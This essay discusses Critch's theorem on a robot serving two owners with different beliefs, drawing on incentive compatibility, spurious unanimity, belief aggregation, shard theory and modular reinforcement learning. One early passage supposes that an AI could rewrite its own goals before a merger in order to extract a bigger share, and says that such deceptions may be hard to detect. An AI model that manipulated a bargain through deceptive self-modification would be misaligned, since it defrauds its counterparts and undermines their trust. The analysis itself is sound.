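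### Who holds the power

The plug is an example of a more general objection to Pareto-optimal agreements. Suppose Alice and Bob each make half of their household's decisions. Their decisions will sometimes conflict, for instance if she plans a holiday for the week he has hired builders. Both might do better if Alice made every decision and gave Bob's wishes their proper weight. But once she had that power, she would have no selfish reason to keep giving his wishes any weight, so Bob would be unwise to agree. People often keep some power for themselves even when this is inefficient, and countries accept the inefficiencies of democratic competition for a similar reason.

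On this view, parties who cannot bind each other should give up on Pareto optimality and look for incentive-compatible procedures, in which each party does best by following the procedure honestly. In the classic example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Neither has to trust the other or reveal how much they like cake. In the coloured cake example, Alice would cut the cake in half and each would get 20, which is 7 less than each would expect from the Pareto-optimal policy.

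Parties who settle for less than a Pareto-optimal policy are passing up a deal that both would prefer, so they have a reason to look for better ways to commit to one. AI systems might have a way that people lack. Two of them could build a successor together, each checking that it runs the program they agreed on. They could then give it all their resources and shut down, so the loser could not break the agreement.

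This would work best for systems whose programs state their goals explicitly. Inspecting a neural network that nobody can interpret does not reveal what it wants, so the two systems could not be sure what to combine. Inspection also makes a new kind of manipulation possible. Before the merger, an AI could rewrite itself so that it really did become furious whenever it got no cake, then prove this to demand a larger share. The other side could insist on bargaining over each AI's original goals, as reconstructed from its training records. Each side would then have to detect the other's deceptions, and it isn't clear that an AI could do this with one as capable as itself.

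The theorem survives this objection, but the parties have fewer policies to choose from. They can still pick the best policy that nobody would walk away from, as Alice and Bob did when they settled for a bet of an eighth of a cake. But the robot's weights would then have to depend on what each owner could gain by leaving, as well as on the likelihoods.

### How a false report can pay

The robot also has to know what the owners believe. One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought that the rule removes the problem of cheating, because each principal has an interest in supplying a model that explains the observations well. This is right in one respect. If Alice believes that red has a probability of 90% and reports q, the expected logarithm of her likelihood is

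0.9 × ln q + 0.1 × ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q is 0.9. A principal who wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of their weight, as a Kelly bettor does with money, would tell the truth.

Alice wants cake, however, and she can get more of it by lying. Suppose the starting weights are fixed at ½ each, Bob truthfully reports 10% for red, and Alice reports 50%. After a red cake, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, so she has 83% and still gets the whole cake. After a green one, they are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9. She has 36%, just above the third she needs for the robot to halve the cake. By their true beliefs, the owners now expect

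Alice: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29

Bob: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

An honest report would have given her 90% of the weight after a red cake, but two thirds is enough to get her the whole cake. By understating her confidence in red, she gives up weight she doesn't need and gains enough weight when the cake isn't red to get half of it. Reporting any probability of red between 20% and 55% has the same effect.

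Bob can do the same by reporting 50%. The table shows what Alice and Bob expect, given their true beliefs, for each pair of reports.

| | Bob reports 10% red | Bob reports 50% red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice reports 90% red | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% red | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Bob reports, Alice gains 2 by lying, and the same is true of Bob. If both lie, the robot detects no disagreement and halves every cake, so the owners don't get the bet they both wanted.

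So far the starting weights have been fixed, but Bob might refuse a deal that gives him less than the 20 he could get from half a cake. Alice could still gain by lying. If she sticks to her report of 50%, she must also act as though she would refuse any deal worth less than 20 to her under that belief. The Pareto-optimal deals that meet both conditions choose at random between two policies. Both give Alice a red cake, but one gives Bob a green cake and the other splits it equally. As the probability of splitting the green cake rises, Alice's expected utility under her true belief rises from 28 to 28.6, and Bob's falls from 22.5 to 20. Alice therefore gains from the lie if honest bargaining between equals would have given them 27 each.

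In Critch's model none of this can happen, because the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs. He lists incentive compatibility among the problems a practical version would have to solve, and describes two other ways to cheat. Alice could exaggerate how well she would do without a deal, so that Bob offers her a higher starting weight. She could also misstate her beliefs to make the robot's decisions seem to affect her more than they do.

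The second trick can be hard to detect. Suppose the owners have equal weights, and a day of gardening would raise Alice's expected utility by 0.1 and lower Bob's by 0.2. If Alice reports her beliefs honestly, the robot will stay indoors. If she claims that the garden will die without daily care, so that each day of gardening is worth 0.3 to her, the robot will garden every day. Because it will never see what happens to a neglected garden, it will get no evidence against her claim, and she will lose no weight for lying.

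### Rules that reward honesty

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an algorithm combines forecasts from several experts and gives more weight to those who have been more accurate. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) supposes that each expert reports whatever maximises their expected weight. A rule for updating the weights is incentive-compatible if, at every step, each expert does best by reporting their true belief. The paper also considers a stronger condition, under which a group of experts who can share their gains has no reason to lie together.

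Critch's formula is a multiplicative-weights rule, which multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that depends on how good their forecast was. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) gives examples in which experts gain influence over such algorithms by misreporting. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) notes that this can happen even when the factor comes from a scoring method that would reward honesty on its own. This happens because experts care about their share of the total weight, which also depends on how the others score.

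The gain from this kind of lie can be tiny. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 60%, Bob reports 20%, and they start with equal weights. Alice maximises her expected share of the weight after one day by reporting about 56%, but this raises it only from 58.33% to 58.40%. In the cake example, the incentive to lie comes almost entirely from what a party can get with the weight.

The 2020 paper constructs rules that are incentive-compatible and still have low regret, meaning the algorithm does not do much worse than the best expert. It deals mainly with experts who look only one step ahead. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends exact truthfulness to experts who look further ahead, but assumes their beliefs about different rounds are independent. That assumption would exclude an owner who learns from a wet June to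 expect a wet July. The rules also don't transfer directly to Alice and Bob, because they care about what the robot does with their weights. A robot that used a different updating rule to keep its owners honest would give up the likelihood factors that Pareto optimality requires.

Economists have studied lies about utilities as well as beliefs. They consider plans that assign an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as "all to Alice if red, all to Bob if green". A rule that chooses a plan from people's reported beliefs and utilities is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting either. It is ex-post efficient if the outcome in each state is Pareto-optimal once the state is known. Sprumont (2016), in *Strategy-proof choice of acts*, proved that every two-person rule with both properties picks, in each state, the favourite outcome of one person or the other. *Strategyproof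 Choice of Acts* extends this to larger groups. *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* reaches a similar conclusion after replacing efficiency with a weaker requirement, that the rule choose a plan whenever it is everyone's favourite. Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, studies rules that also treat everyone alike, in a setting where the available outcomes can differ from state to state.

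Suppose a rule gives Alice her favourite outcome if the cake is red and Bob his if it is green, unless both ask to swap colours. Neither can gain by lying, because a person's request matters only if the other has also asked to swap, and then asking truthfully gets them the colour they prefer. With their actual beliefs, neither asks to swap, and both expect 27. The rule does worse when they agree about the colour. If both thought red and green equally likely, each would expect 15 under this rule, compared with 20 from halving the cake.

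These theorems apply to rules that must work for any preferences people might report, including a wish for someone else to have the cake. If everybody already knows that Alice and Bob each want as much as possible, always halving the cake is also strategy-proof, because it ignores their reports. But they would like a rule that settles a bet when they disagree and shares the cake when they don't. Critch's formula does this when the reports are honest, but it also gives Alice and Bob a reason to lie about whether they disagree.

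### Trading information

A party may also have useful knowledge that it has not shared. Critch suggests that if Alice knows Bob has seen things she hasn't, she could accept a lower starting weight in exchange for that information.

Such a trade is possible only if the information is useful for more than winning the bet. Suppose Bob has secretly seen that the cake is green. If he signs the agreement without telling Alice, he is sure to get the whole cake, worth 30 to him. If he shows her the cake first, they no longer disagree, and with equal weights each gets half, worth 20. Alice can't make up his loss without giving him the whole cake. But if Bob knows that a pipe is leaking under the tomatoes, the robot can use this to save the garden, so Alice can give up some weight in exchange and still come out ahead. The formula gives Bob a reason to keep quiet about anything the robot will later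 observe, because he gains weight by predicting it better than Alice does.

Critch sketched a way for the parties to settle their beliefs before the robot starts. Each would state what they would believe as a function of what the other believes, and a mathematical procedure would look for a pair of beliefs at which neither would change their belief given the other's. He noted that there may be more than one such pair. For example, if Alice and Bob were each willing to adopt the other's probability of rain, any shared probability would qualify, and the procedure would give them no way to choose between 20% and 60%.

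## Whether agreement based on contradictory beliefs should count

Even if Alice and Bob report their beliefs honestly and neither can back out, Critch's theorem still assumes that a policy is better if both owners prefer it in advance. Many economists and philosophers reject this assumption when the owners agree only because their beliefs contradict each other.

### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either could back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which means death. A duel is therefore attractive only to a man who puts his chance of winning above 5/6, or about 83%. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, use the same utilities and make each man 85% sure that he will win. By his own beliefs, each expects

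0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1.

Both men prefer to fight, but their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. No single belief could make the duel attractive to both, because the first man's chance of winning would have to be above 5/6 and also below 1/6. Similarly, the bet on the cake beats an even split for Alice only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and for Bob only if it is below 1/3.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls agreement based on contradictory beliefs spurious unanimity. In his example, a poor country could have a bridge to a richer neighbour at no cost. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Mongin argues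 that an outside observer needs reasons to favour the bridge, and that a preference alone is not a reason. The observer must therefore look at people's reasons for wanting the bridge, which here conflict. Mongin concludes only that the unanimous preference is no argument for the bridge, not that it shouldn't be built.

Blume and colleagues describe a more extreme case. A town has N groups of equal size, and a proposal will benefit one group and harm the others. Which group benefits depends on which of N possible situations arises. If each group is sure that it will be the one to benefit, everyone votes for the proposal, although everyone also knows that it will harm most of the town (90% of it if there are ten groups).

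People can also agree on a decision rule for contradictory reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes more than two thirds of voters share its view. Alice and Bob are in a similar position when they choose the robot's policy.

Mongin applies his argument even where nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will bring both convenience and the end of the old way of life, and each group supports it for one effect while disliking the other. Mongin thinks this agreement shouldn't count either. By the same reasoning, if Alice wants a robot for the garden and Bob wants it for the house, and each dislikes the time it spends on the other's jobs, their agreement would not count in favour of the robot. That seems too strong, since most compromises are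 like this. Blume and colleagues have a narrower, more convincing objection. They accept people's tastes as given but not their beliefs, because people who are wrong about the facts would regard their own choices as mistakes if they knew the truth.

### Why a group with one set of beliefs cannot respect every agreement

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved that the problem goes beyond a few odd examples. Suppose a group's members differ in both beliefs and tastes, and the group must maximise expected utility, using one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome. As Mongin summarises the theorem, a group that follows every unanimous strict preference must adopt one member's beliefs or one member's tastes. If it must also follow the members who have a preference when the others are indifferent, no group can meet all the conditions.

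The cake shows why. Let x be the outcome if the cake is red and y the outcome if it is green. To respect every agreement between Alice and Bob, the group has to score policies by a weighted sum of their expected utilities, for the same geometrical reason as in Critch's theorem. The score is

[0.9w₁U₁(x) + 0.1w₂U₂(x)] + [0.1w₁U₁(y) + 0.9w₂U₂(y)].

A group with a single probability q for red and a single utility function W would instead use

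q × W(x) + (1 − q) × W(y).

For the two scores to match, the first bracket requires W to weight Alice's utility to Bob's in the ratio 9w₁ to w₂, and the second requires a ratio of w₁ to 9w₂. W can satisfy both only if w₁ or w₂ is zero. If w₂ is zero, the group adopts Alice's beliefs and tastes. The conflict would also disappear if the owners shared their beliefs or wanted the same outcomes.

Critch's robot respects every agreement and can give both owners positive weight. This does not contradict the theorem, because in the mixture, as Critch defines it, the robot's utility depends on the hidden coin as well as the outcome. "Alice gets the whole cake" is worth 30 if the coin came up 1 and nothing if it came up 2. The robot maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, but over combinations of a coin result and an outcome.

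The coin's result is also correlated with the colour of the cake. If the owners start with equal weights and we describe the robot without mentioning the coin, it puts the chance of red at 50% and values outcomes at 0.9U₁ + 0.1U₂ when the cake is red and 0.1U₁ + 0.9U₂ when it is green. The robot therefore behaves as if the colour affected how much each owner's happiness matters, though neither owner thinks so. Economists call a utility function that varies in this way state-dependent, and Mongin's statement of the theorem excludes such functions.

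Sprumont makes a similar trade-off. According to Pivato and Tchouante's *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), he keeps the full unanimity condition and gives up the requirement that society maximise expected utility with one set of beliefs, partly because state-dependent utility makes it hard to tell what people believe.

For example, suppose that Alice thinks red and green equally likely but enjoys red cake nine times as much as green. She would make the same choices about this cake as the Alice who is 90% sure of red. If Bob agrees with her about the odds but enjoys green cake nine times as much as red, giving red cakes to her and green ones to him is plainly sensible, and their agreement doesn't depend on contradictory beliefs. An observer who sees only their choices cannot distinguish this case from the original one. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian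 Aggregation*, mentions two opposite reactions. One is to trust unanimity less, since any agreement might be spurious. The other is to respect it fully, on the grounds that the distinction between spurious and genuine agreement has no clear meaning.

*Spurious unanimity revisited* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that people's preferences may contain enough information for a collective judgement, provided we do not consider each pair of options in isolation. This means giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a standard condition in the theory of group choice under which a group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

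### Averaging the beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues still require the group to have one set of beliefs, but they weaken the unanimity condition. Their restricted Pareto condition applies only when all members agree on the probability of every outcome of the options they are comparing. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. Gilboa and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities.

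Surprisingly, a condition about shared beliefs determines what the group believes even when its members disagree. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50% likely. Each member is indifferent between getting A if the event happens and B if it doesn't, and getting B if it happens and A if it doesn't. The group must also be indifferent, so it too must give the event a probability of 50%. The proof then uses geometry to extend this result to events on which the members disagree.

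With equal weights, the group puts the chance of red at 50% and halves the cake. It would make the same choice with any single probability for red, because the bet is worth 15 on average and halving is worth 20. The group also rejects the duel, which has an average utility of −2. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify a duel, not that nobody should fight one. They cite a similar case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers option A, but the averages of their probabilities and utilities favour option B. Raiffa thought B was the right choice.

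Averaging causes problems when the group learns something. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second man might have a better weapon, and then everyone learns that he doesn't. The table shows the probabilities of the three possible situations.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First man, before | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man, before | 15% | 15% | 70% |
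| Average, before | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Average, updated by Bayes' rule | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Average of the men's updated beliefs | 72% | 28% | 0% |

The last two rows should be the same but aren't. In this version, the group's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does, so its expected utility from the duel is 0.08 using the fourth row and −0.19 using the fifth. Whether the group approves of the duel therefore depends on whether it averages before or after the news.

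Dietrich's solution is a geometric average. With equal weights, we multiply the two men's probabilities for each situation, take the square root, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. This gives 80% and 20% after the news, whether we average or update first. The order doesn't matter because learning that there is no better weapon leaves each man's odds between the other two situations unchanged, and the group's odds are the geometric average of theirs. Dietrich proves that, with at least three possible situations, only geometric averaging of beliefs combined with ordinary averaging of utilities lets a group update by Bayes' rule, change its preferences continuously as its members' change, and respect unanimous indifference when its members share all their beliefs. In the cake example, geometric averaging of 90% and 10% again gives 50%, so the robot halves the cake.

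Dietrich uses an even weaker unanimity condition than Gilboa and colleagues because even an agreed probability can rest on contradictory beliefs. Suppose everyone thinks Brexit would harm the British economy. Some think so because they believe the government's advisers predicted harm and are reliable. Others think so because they believe the advisers denied it would cause harm and are usually wrong.

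An ordinary average also obeys Bayes' rule if we multiply the weight on each person's beliefs by the probability that person had assigned to the evidence. The first man gave the news a probability of 90% and the second gave it 30%, so equal weights become 75% and 25%. The weighted average of their updated beliefs is then 83%, as Bayes' rule requires. Dietrich's framework excludes this method because it does not let the weights depend on past predictions. A robot could use this method to give the better predictor more influence over its beliefs but not over its goals. After one rainy day, for instance, it would raise its forecast of rain from 40% to 50% because Alice predicted better, but it would weigh the garden against the house as before. Critch admits that it is a little counterintuitive for a machine to reward good predictions by attending more to the predictor's utility function. The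 robot has to do so only if it must also carry out the bets that both owners want.

Averaging people's beliefs can mislead when they have private information. Mongin gives an example with an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer asks each for the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If Alice drew a white ball, she answers 10%, since the total is even only if Bob drew one too. If both answer 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white balls and that the total is certainly even, yet any average of their answers is 10%. The example does not apply to Critch's owners, who have already shared what they know. But it shows that the right way to combine beliefs depends on where the beliefs came from. Mudekereza (2026), in *Belief Aggregation under Costly Information*, reaches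 a similar conclusion with a model in which different ways of acquiring information justify different averages. Pivato and Tchouante treat the choice of a group's beliefs as a problem about knowledge and the choice of its utility function as a problem of ethics. Their theorem addresses only the choice of utility function.

Billot and Qu have people average their own opinions. In each round of deliberation, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions. Suppose Alice gives equal weight to her own view and Bob's, while Bob gives ¾ to his own and ¼ to hers. They approach a consensus that puts a third of the weight on her original view and two thirds on his, which makes the chance of red about 37%. If they use geometric averages, it is about 32%. Once they agree, the bet can no longer appeal to both of them, and a robot that weights them equally halves the cake.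 However, Critch's model assumes that deliberation has failed to produce agreement.

### Judging by every reasonable belief

A mediator may not want to choose any particular belief. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Each was 90% sure he was right. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, though together they were certain to lose $50.

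Brunnermeier and colleagues treat each party's belief, and every weighted average of those beliefs, as reasonable. They call an arrangement belief-neutral inefficient if, for each reasonable belief, some alternative would be better for one party and worse for none when both are judged by that belief. The pillow bet is inefficient in this sense, and so is the bet on the cake. Even if the chance of red is 90%, so that the bet gives Alice 27 and Bob 3, a lottery with a 70% chance of giving Alice the cake and a 30% chance of halving it would give Alice 27 and Bob 6. Halving the cake is efficient under every belief.

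The criterion sometimes gives no answer. Suppose Wilson instead thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, so destroying it would be worth $100. The bet creates value under his belief but wastes a pillow under Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner not to intervene in such cases. They also assume that the planner knows some people's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, and they set aside disagreements that come only from different priors. Their case for overruling the parties is therefore weaker for owners like Critch's, whose beliefs may differ without either having reasoned badly.

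Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's no-betting criterion is more cautious. It counts a change as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is at least one belief under which all of them would expect to gain. The criterion does not rank the bet against an even split, because switching to the bet fails the second condition and switching to the even split fails the first.

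Blume and colleagues prove that if two people disagree about the probability of some event, a division of goods that gives something to both and is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs cannot also be Pareto-optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are. The proof requires a good that people can divide as finely as they like. If the robot can only halve a cake or give it away whole, there are exceptions, such as the policy that halves a red cake and gives Bob all of a green one.

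However, an arrangement can be inefficient without any particular replacement being better for everyone. Halving the cake is better than the bet for both owners, by the true probabilities, only if the chance of red is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the chance is 90%, Alice would lose 7 units by halving. Blume and colleagues find no criterion fully compelling when beliefs differ, including the one in Critch's theorem. They instead simulate restrictions on financial markets under many possible assumptions about the true probabilities, and argue that a restriction deserves support if it helps under most of them.

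The problem remains when people hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians who both put the chance of some event between 20% and 80%. A reform would give the first a utility of 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the reverse for the second. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform is better for the first at the high end of the range and for the second at the low end. But no single probability makes it better for both, and their average utility from it is −20 whether or not the event happens. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always respects this kind of shared reluctance must usually ignore some members' tastes, even if everyone has the same range.

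Other recent work also finds that a group must compromise. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility theorem, for groups that can treat their members' beliefs more flexibly. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) avoids impossibility by requiring the group to follow only preferences that every member holds unambiguously. The group's beliefs must then lie within the ranges that some of its members share. If Alice's only probability is 90% and Bob's is 10%, their ranges don't overlap.

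### The case for respecting the agreement

Critch's owners write their own contract with no planner above them, and they can judge it only by their own beliefs. Even if a manufacturer built the robot to halve every cake, Alice and Bob could still promise each other to hand over their halves depending on the colour. To prevent the bet, someone would also have to stop them from making side deals.

Refusing a spurious agreement can also lead to a worse outcome. Critch points out that if a shared system is not attractive enough, the parties will not build it, and the question of whose values it should serve becomes moot. Suppose that Alice and Bob will fight over the cake if they reach no deal. Each is 75% sure of winning all of it and would lose 2 units of utility by fighting, so each expects 0.75 × 30 − 2 = 20.5. Both would therefore rather fight than accept half a cake, but they would accept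 the bet, which each values at 27.

An observer with a single set of beliefs would rank the even split first, with a total utility of 40, then the bet, with 30, and then the fight, with 26. The owners' contradictory optimism inflates what they expect from both the fight and the bet. The even split is not on offer, so the observer can support the bet over the fight without counting the owners' agreement as a reason for it.

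Critch does not recommend following the theorem. He told Filan that the result is descriptive and partly negative, and said, "I don't think that's how you should do things." His example was their interview, which he had agreed to record on an online service that he assumed was careful with people's data. If the service violated his privacy, he would have lost a bet he hadn't realized he was making, and without the false belief he might never have agreed to the interview. He thought that having no interview might be ethically right in that case, but he worried that a failure to cooperate over AI could lead countries to war.

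Critch sees a trade-off here between cooperation and fairness. A policy that appeals to everyone in advance rewards those whose beliefs were accurate when they signed, and it may appeal to the others partly because they are mistaken. When Filan asked how the research could do harm, Critch imagined that people might adopt the formula because it looked good to each of them, and that those with false beliefs would then "end up getting really screwed over". Earlier in the interview, Filan suggested that the stock market also rewards people who know more, and that it seems stable. Critch answered that people had revolted against it, as in Occupy Wall Street, and that one of its faults is giving so many resources to those who predict it best.

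Critch hoped that people would design ways for the parties to share information, so that they start on a more equal footing. This would help if one party knows something the other doesn't, as in his version of the interview example, where Filan knew the service was bad. Two owners who have already shared all their information and still disagree would not benefit. Critch suggested adding fairness as a constraint, but said he had no theorem for how to balance it against cooperation.

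A limit on losses would be one such constraint. Suppose the robot can cut the cake in any proportion, utility rises linearly between the original values, and the owners agree that the loser of the bet will always get a quarter. The loser then has 10 and the winner 25, so each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5. This is less than the 27 they expect from the full bet, but still enough to keep them from fighting, and neither ends up with nothing.

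## Whether the values inside one agent hold separate beliefs

Suppose Alice and Bob's neighbour cares about both her garden and her house but rarely has time for both. She is then a composite agent, meaning a single agent whose behaviour results from several values that can conflict. Critch's formula can shift influence between her values only if they come with different beliefs. If she has a single forecast, say a 40% chance of rain, then the likelihood ratio when it rains is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, and the weights stay fixed, as they do for owners who agree. For rain to triple the garden's weight relative to the house's, the value favouring the garden would have to come with a forecast three times as high, such as a 60% chance of rain against 20%.

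### Shards and their shared world model

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how inner values form, which is summarised in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022). On this account, a human value is a shard, meaning an influence on decisions that only some situations activate. Shards grow through reinforcement. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. Udell and Noosphere89 define shards broadly enough to include computations in artificial neural networks as well as in brains.

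In the usual version of the theory, all the shards in a brain share one world model. A child's liking for juice and her liking for company respond to different things, but both draw on the same knowledge of what is in the fridge and who is coming to visit. In an online summary of the theory, LawrenceC adds that shards normally influence a common planner, in ways that have worked before, rather than planning themselves. For example, a juice shard might bring back a memory of drinking juice because that memory led the planner to choose plans with juice in them in the past.

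If shards share a world model, a Pareto-optimal compromise between them has fixed weights, but their actual influence still changes for other reasons. A juice shard is active when juice is nearby, and it grows stronger if the plans it promotes lead to reward. Similarly, if someone enjoys a wet afternoon in the garden, the enjoyment strengthens their gardening shard whether or not they expected the rain.

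The shared world model is a guess. The theory's proponents expect that even the most advanced shards will lack private world models, but they admit they have little evidence about advanced shards. There is some reason to doubt the guess. People who are upset remember bad events more easily than people who are happy, so a value that mostly operates in one mood may draw on different memories from a value that operates in another. In some kinds of psychotherapy, such as Internal Family Systems, people talk to parts of themselves, and these parts seem to have their own views of the facts.

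A further reason comes from the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy, who hypothesize that someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar remembers how each tasted and how they felt after eating it. These memories are stored in different places and have to take turns reaching the part of the brain that makes the decision, which would explain why choosing takes time. A memory that licking juice tasted sweet contains a small prediction about the world and a push towards licking the juice. If shards are made of such memories, each shard has its own small world model.

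Even this would not be enough for Critch's formula, which compares two forecasts of the same event. The memory of sweet juice predicts how juice will taste but not whether an adult will expect a thank-you, and the reverse is true of the memory of being taught to say thank you. No observation can favour one over the other if they never make predictions about the same event. Filling each one's gaps with the other's forecasts would make their predictions identical, so their weights would again stay fixed.

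Moods come closer to holding separate beliefs, since the neighbour might think rain more likely when she is gloomy than when she is cheerful. But the formula needs a forecast from both moods for every observation. If she is cheerful when it rains, something in her would have to keep track of what she would have predicted while gloomy, and give more weight to the value that goes with that mood.

In one model of the mind, subagents can gain influence by predicting well. Someone who had earlier written a series on subagents describes this model in a discussion of LawrenceC's summary. A mechanism chooses between the subagents' competing bids, taking into account past reward and which subagents have predicted successfully. Some subagents pursue goals, while others mostly carry out habits. This model resembles Critch's rule more than shard theory does, though a subagent could still win through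 reward alone. It is a proposal about how minds might work, presented without measurements.

### Coalitions of goals

*Coalitional agency*, a post about how the goals of advanced AI systems might develop, treats an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests with some awareness of their situation. These subagents bargain with one another and with a general tendency to make the agent's goals more systematic. The post calls these ideas speculative. It considers situational awareness plausible for subagents that correspond to broad worldviews, but less so for smaller ones. The worldview subagents are also the most likely to hold separate beliefs, because people with different worldviews usually disagree about facts.

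The post gives the example of a medieval believer whose most important goal is for his soul to go to heaven. If he comes to think that there are no souls and no heaven, he could drop the goal or replace it with something similar, such as avoiding torture while alive. If he kept it unchanged, he would have to base his actions on increasingly strained hypotheticals in which God exists after all.

Critch's formula would treat the unchanged goal as a principal that still believes in heaven, and would use that belief to calculate what serves the goal. If the goal's world model differed from the others only about the afterlife, its weight would stay fixed, as the owners' weights do when they disagree only about the weedkiller.

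In a more developed version of coalitional agency, a mind is a hierarchy of predictions, and a subagent is a cluster of beliefs and goals that roughly fit together. The number of subagents depends on how closely the beliefs and goals in a cluster must fit. Under a strict standard, a subagent might contain only the beliefs and desires about a single object, while under a looser one it could be a whole ideology. This definition gives each subagent its own beliefs, but it is not evidence that brains or trained networks are divided this way.

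This version also draws on a theory in which actions are a kind of prediction. In this theory, a person moves an arm by firmly predicting that it will move, which causes the muscles to move it, and a goal is a prediction that the agent would rather make true than revise. A gardening goal could then gain weight by causing the afternoon in the garden that it had predicted. Critch's "do" excludes this kind of evidence, but a mind that did not distinguish goals from forecasts could not easily exclude it.

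A coalition could also reward good forecasts without favouring the forecaster's goals. One suggestion is to combine the subagents' forecasts through a prediction market, choose plans by auction and settle conflicts between values by voting. Values are treated separately because events can show that a forecast is wrong but not that a value is. If success in the market did not give a subagent more votes, the result would resemble the robot that lets the better predictor influence its beliefs but not its goals.

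*Coalitional agency* mentions Critch's framework as one of several bargaining theories that might help make the idea precise. But it predicts that some unsophisticated subagents will keep considerable influence because they secured it early, as childhood goals still affect an adult's behaviour. Under Critch's rule, an early agreement secures only a starting weight. A childhood goal that kept its early forecasts would lose influence whenever the adult's forecasts were better. It could avoid this by adopting the adult's forecasts, but then the two would share beliefs and their weights would stop changing.

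### Modules that gain control by predicting well

Researchers have built agents in which control does follow predictive accuracy. Doya, Samejima and colleagues (2002), in *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent into modules. Each module pairs a predictor, which forecasts what will happen next, with a controller, which recommends an action. After each observation y, module i receives a responsibility signal,

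λᵢ = P(i) × P(y | i) / (the sum over all modules j of P(j) × P(y | j)).

P(i) is the module's prior weight, and P(y | i) is the probability that its predictor assigned to the observation. This is Bayes' rule, which Critch uses in the same way to update the probabilities of the hidden coin. The signal determines how much each controller affects the agent's action and how much each module learns from the latest step, so a module learns most in the situations it already predicts best.

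To stop control from switching too often, Doya and colleagues base each module's prior weight on its previous responsibility signal, raised to a power α between 0 and 1. If α were 1, the likelihoods would multiply, as they do in Critch's theorem. With a smaller α, old observations gradually lose their effect. In one experiment α was 0.8, so an observation counted about half as much after three steps and about a tenth as much after ten.

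The difference is large when one module consistently predicts better. Suppose two modules start with equal weights and the first gives every observation three times the probability the second does. Under Critch's rule, the odds in the first module's favour reach 59,049 to 1 after ten steps and keep growing. With α at 0.8, they never exceed 243 to 1, and the second module can take over within a few steps if it begins to predict better. The fading memory suits a world in which different modules are right at different times, whereas Critch's mixture assumes that the hidden coin is flipped only once.

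The experiment was a hunting game on a 7 × 7 grid whose opposite edges were joined. In each trial, the prey moved steadily in one of four diagonal directions, which the hunter was not told. Catching it earned 10 points, and each step cost 1. To compare actions, the hunter calculated for each one

the sum over all modules of λᵢ × (the reward module i expected now + the discounted value it expected later).

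This has the same form as the expression that Critch's robot maximises, with modules in place of owners.

After training, each of the four modules had specialised in one direction of movement, and the hunter caught its prey in close to the fewest possible steps. Doya and colleagues compared it with an agent that gave control to whichever module best predicted future reward, which did no better than an agent without modules. They suggest this was because a distant prey is worth about the same whichever way it moves, so predictions of reward did little to show which module to use. Predictions of movement could distinguish the directions even when the prey was far away.

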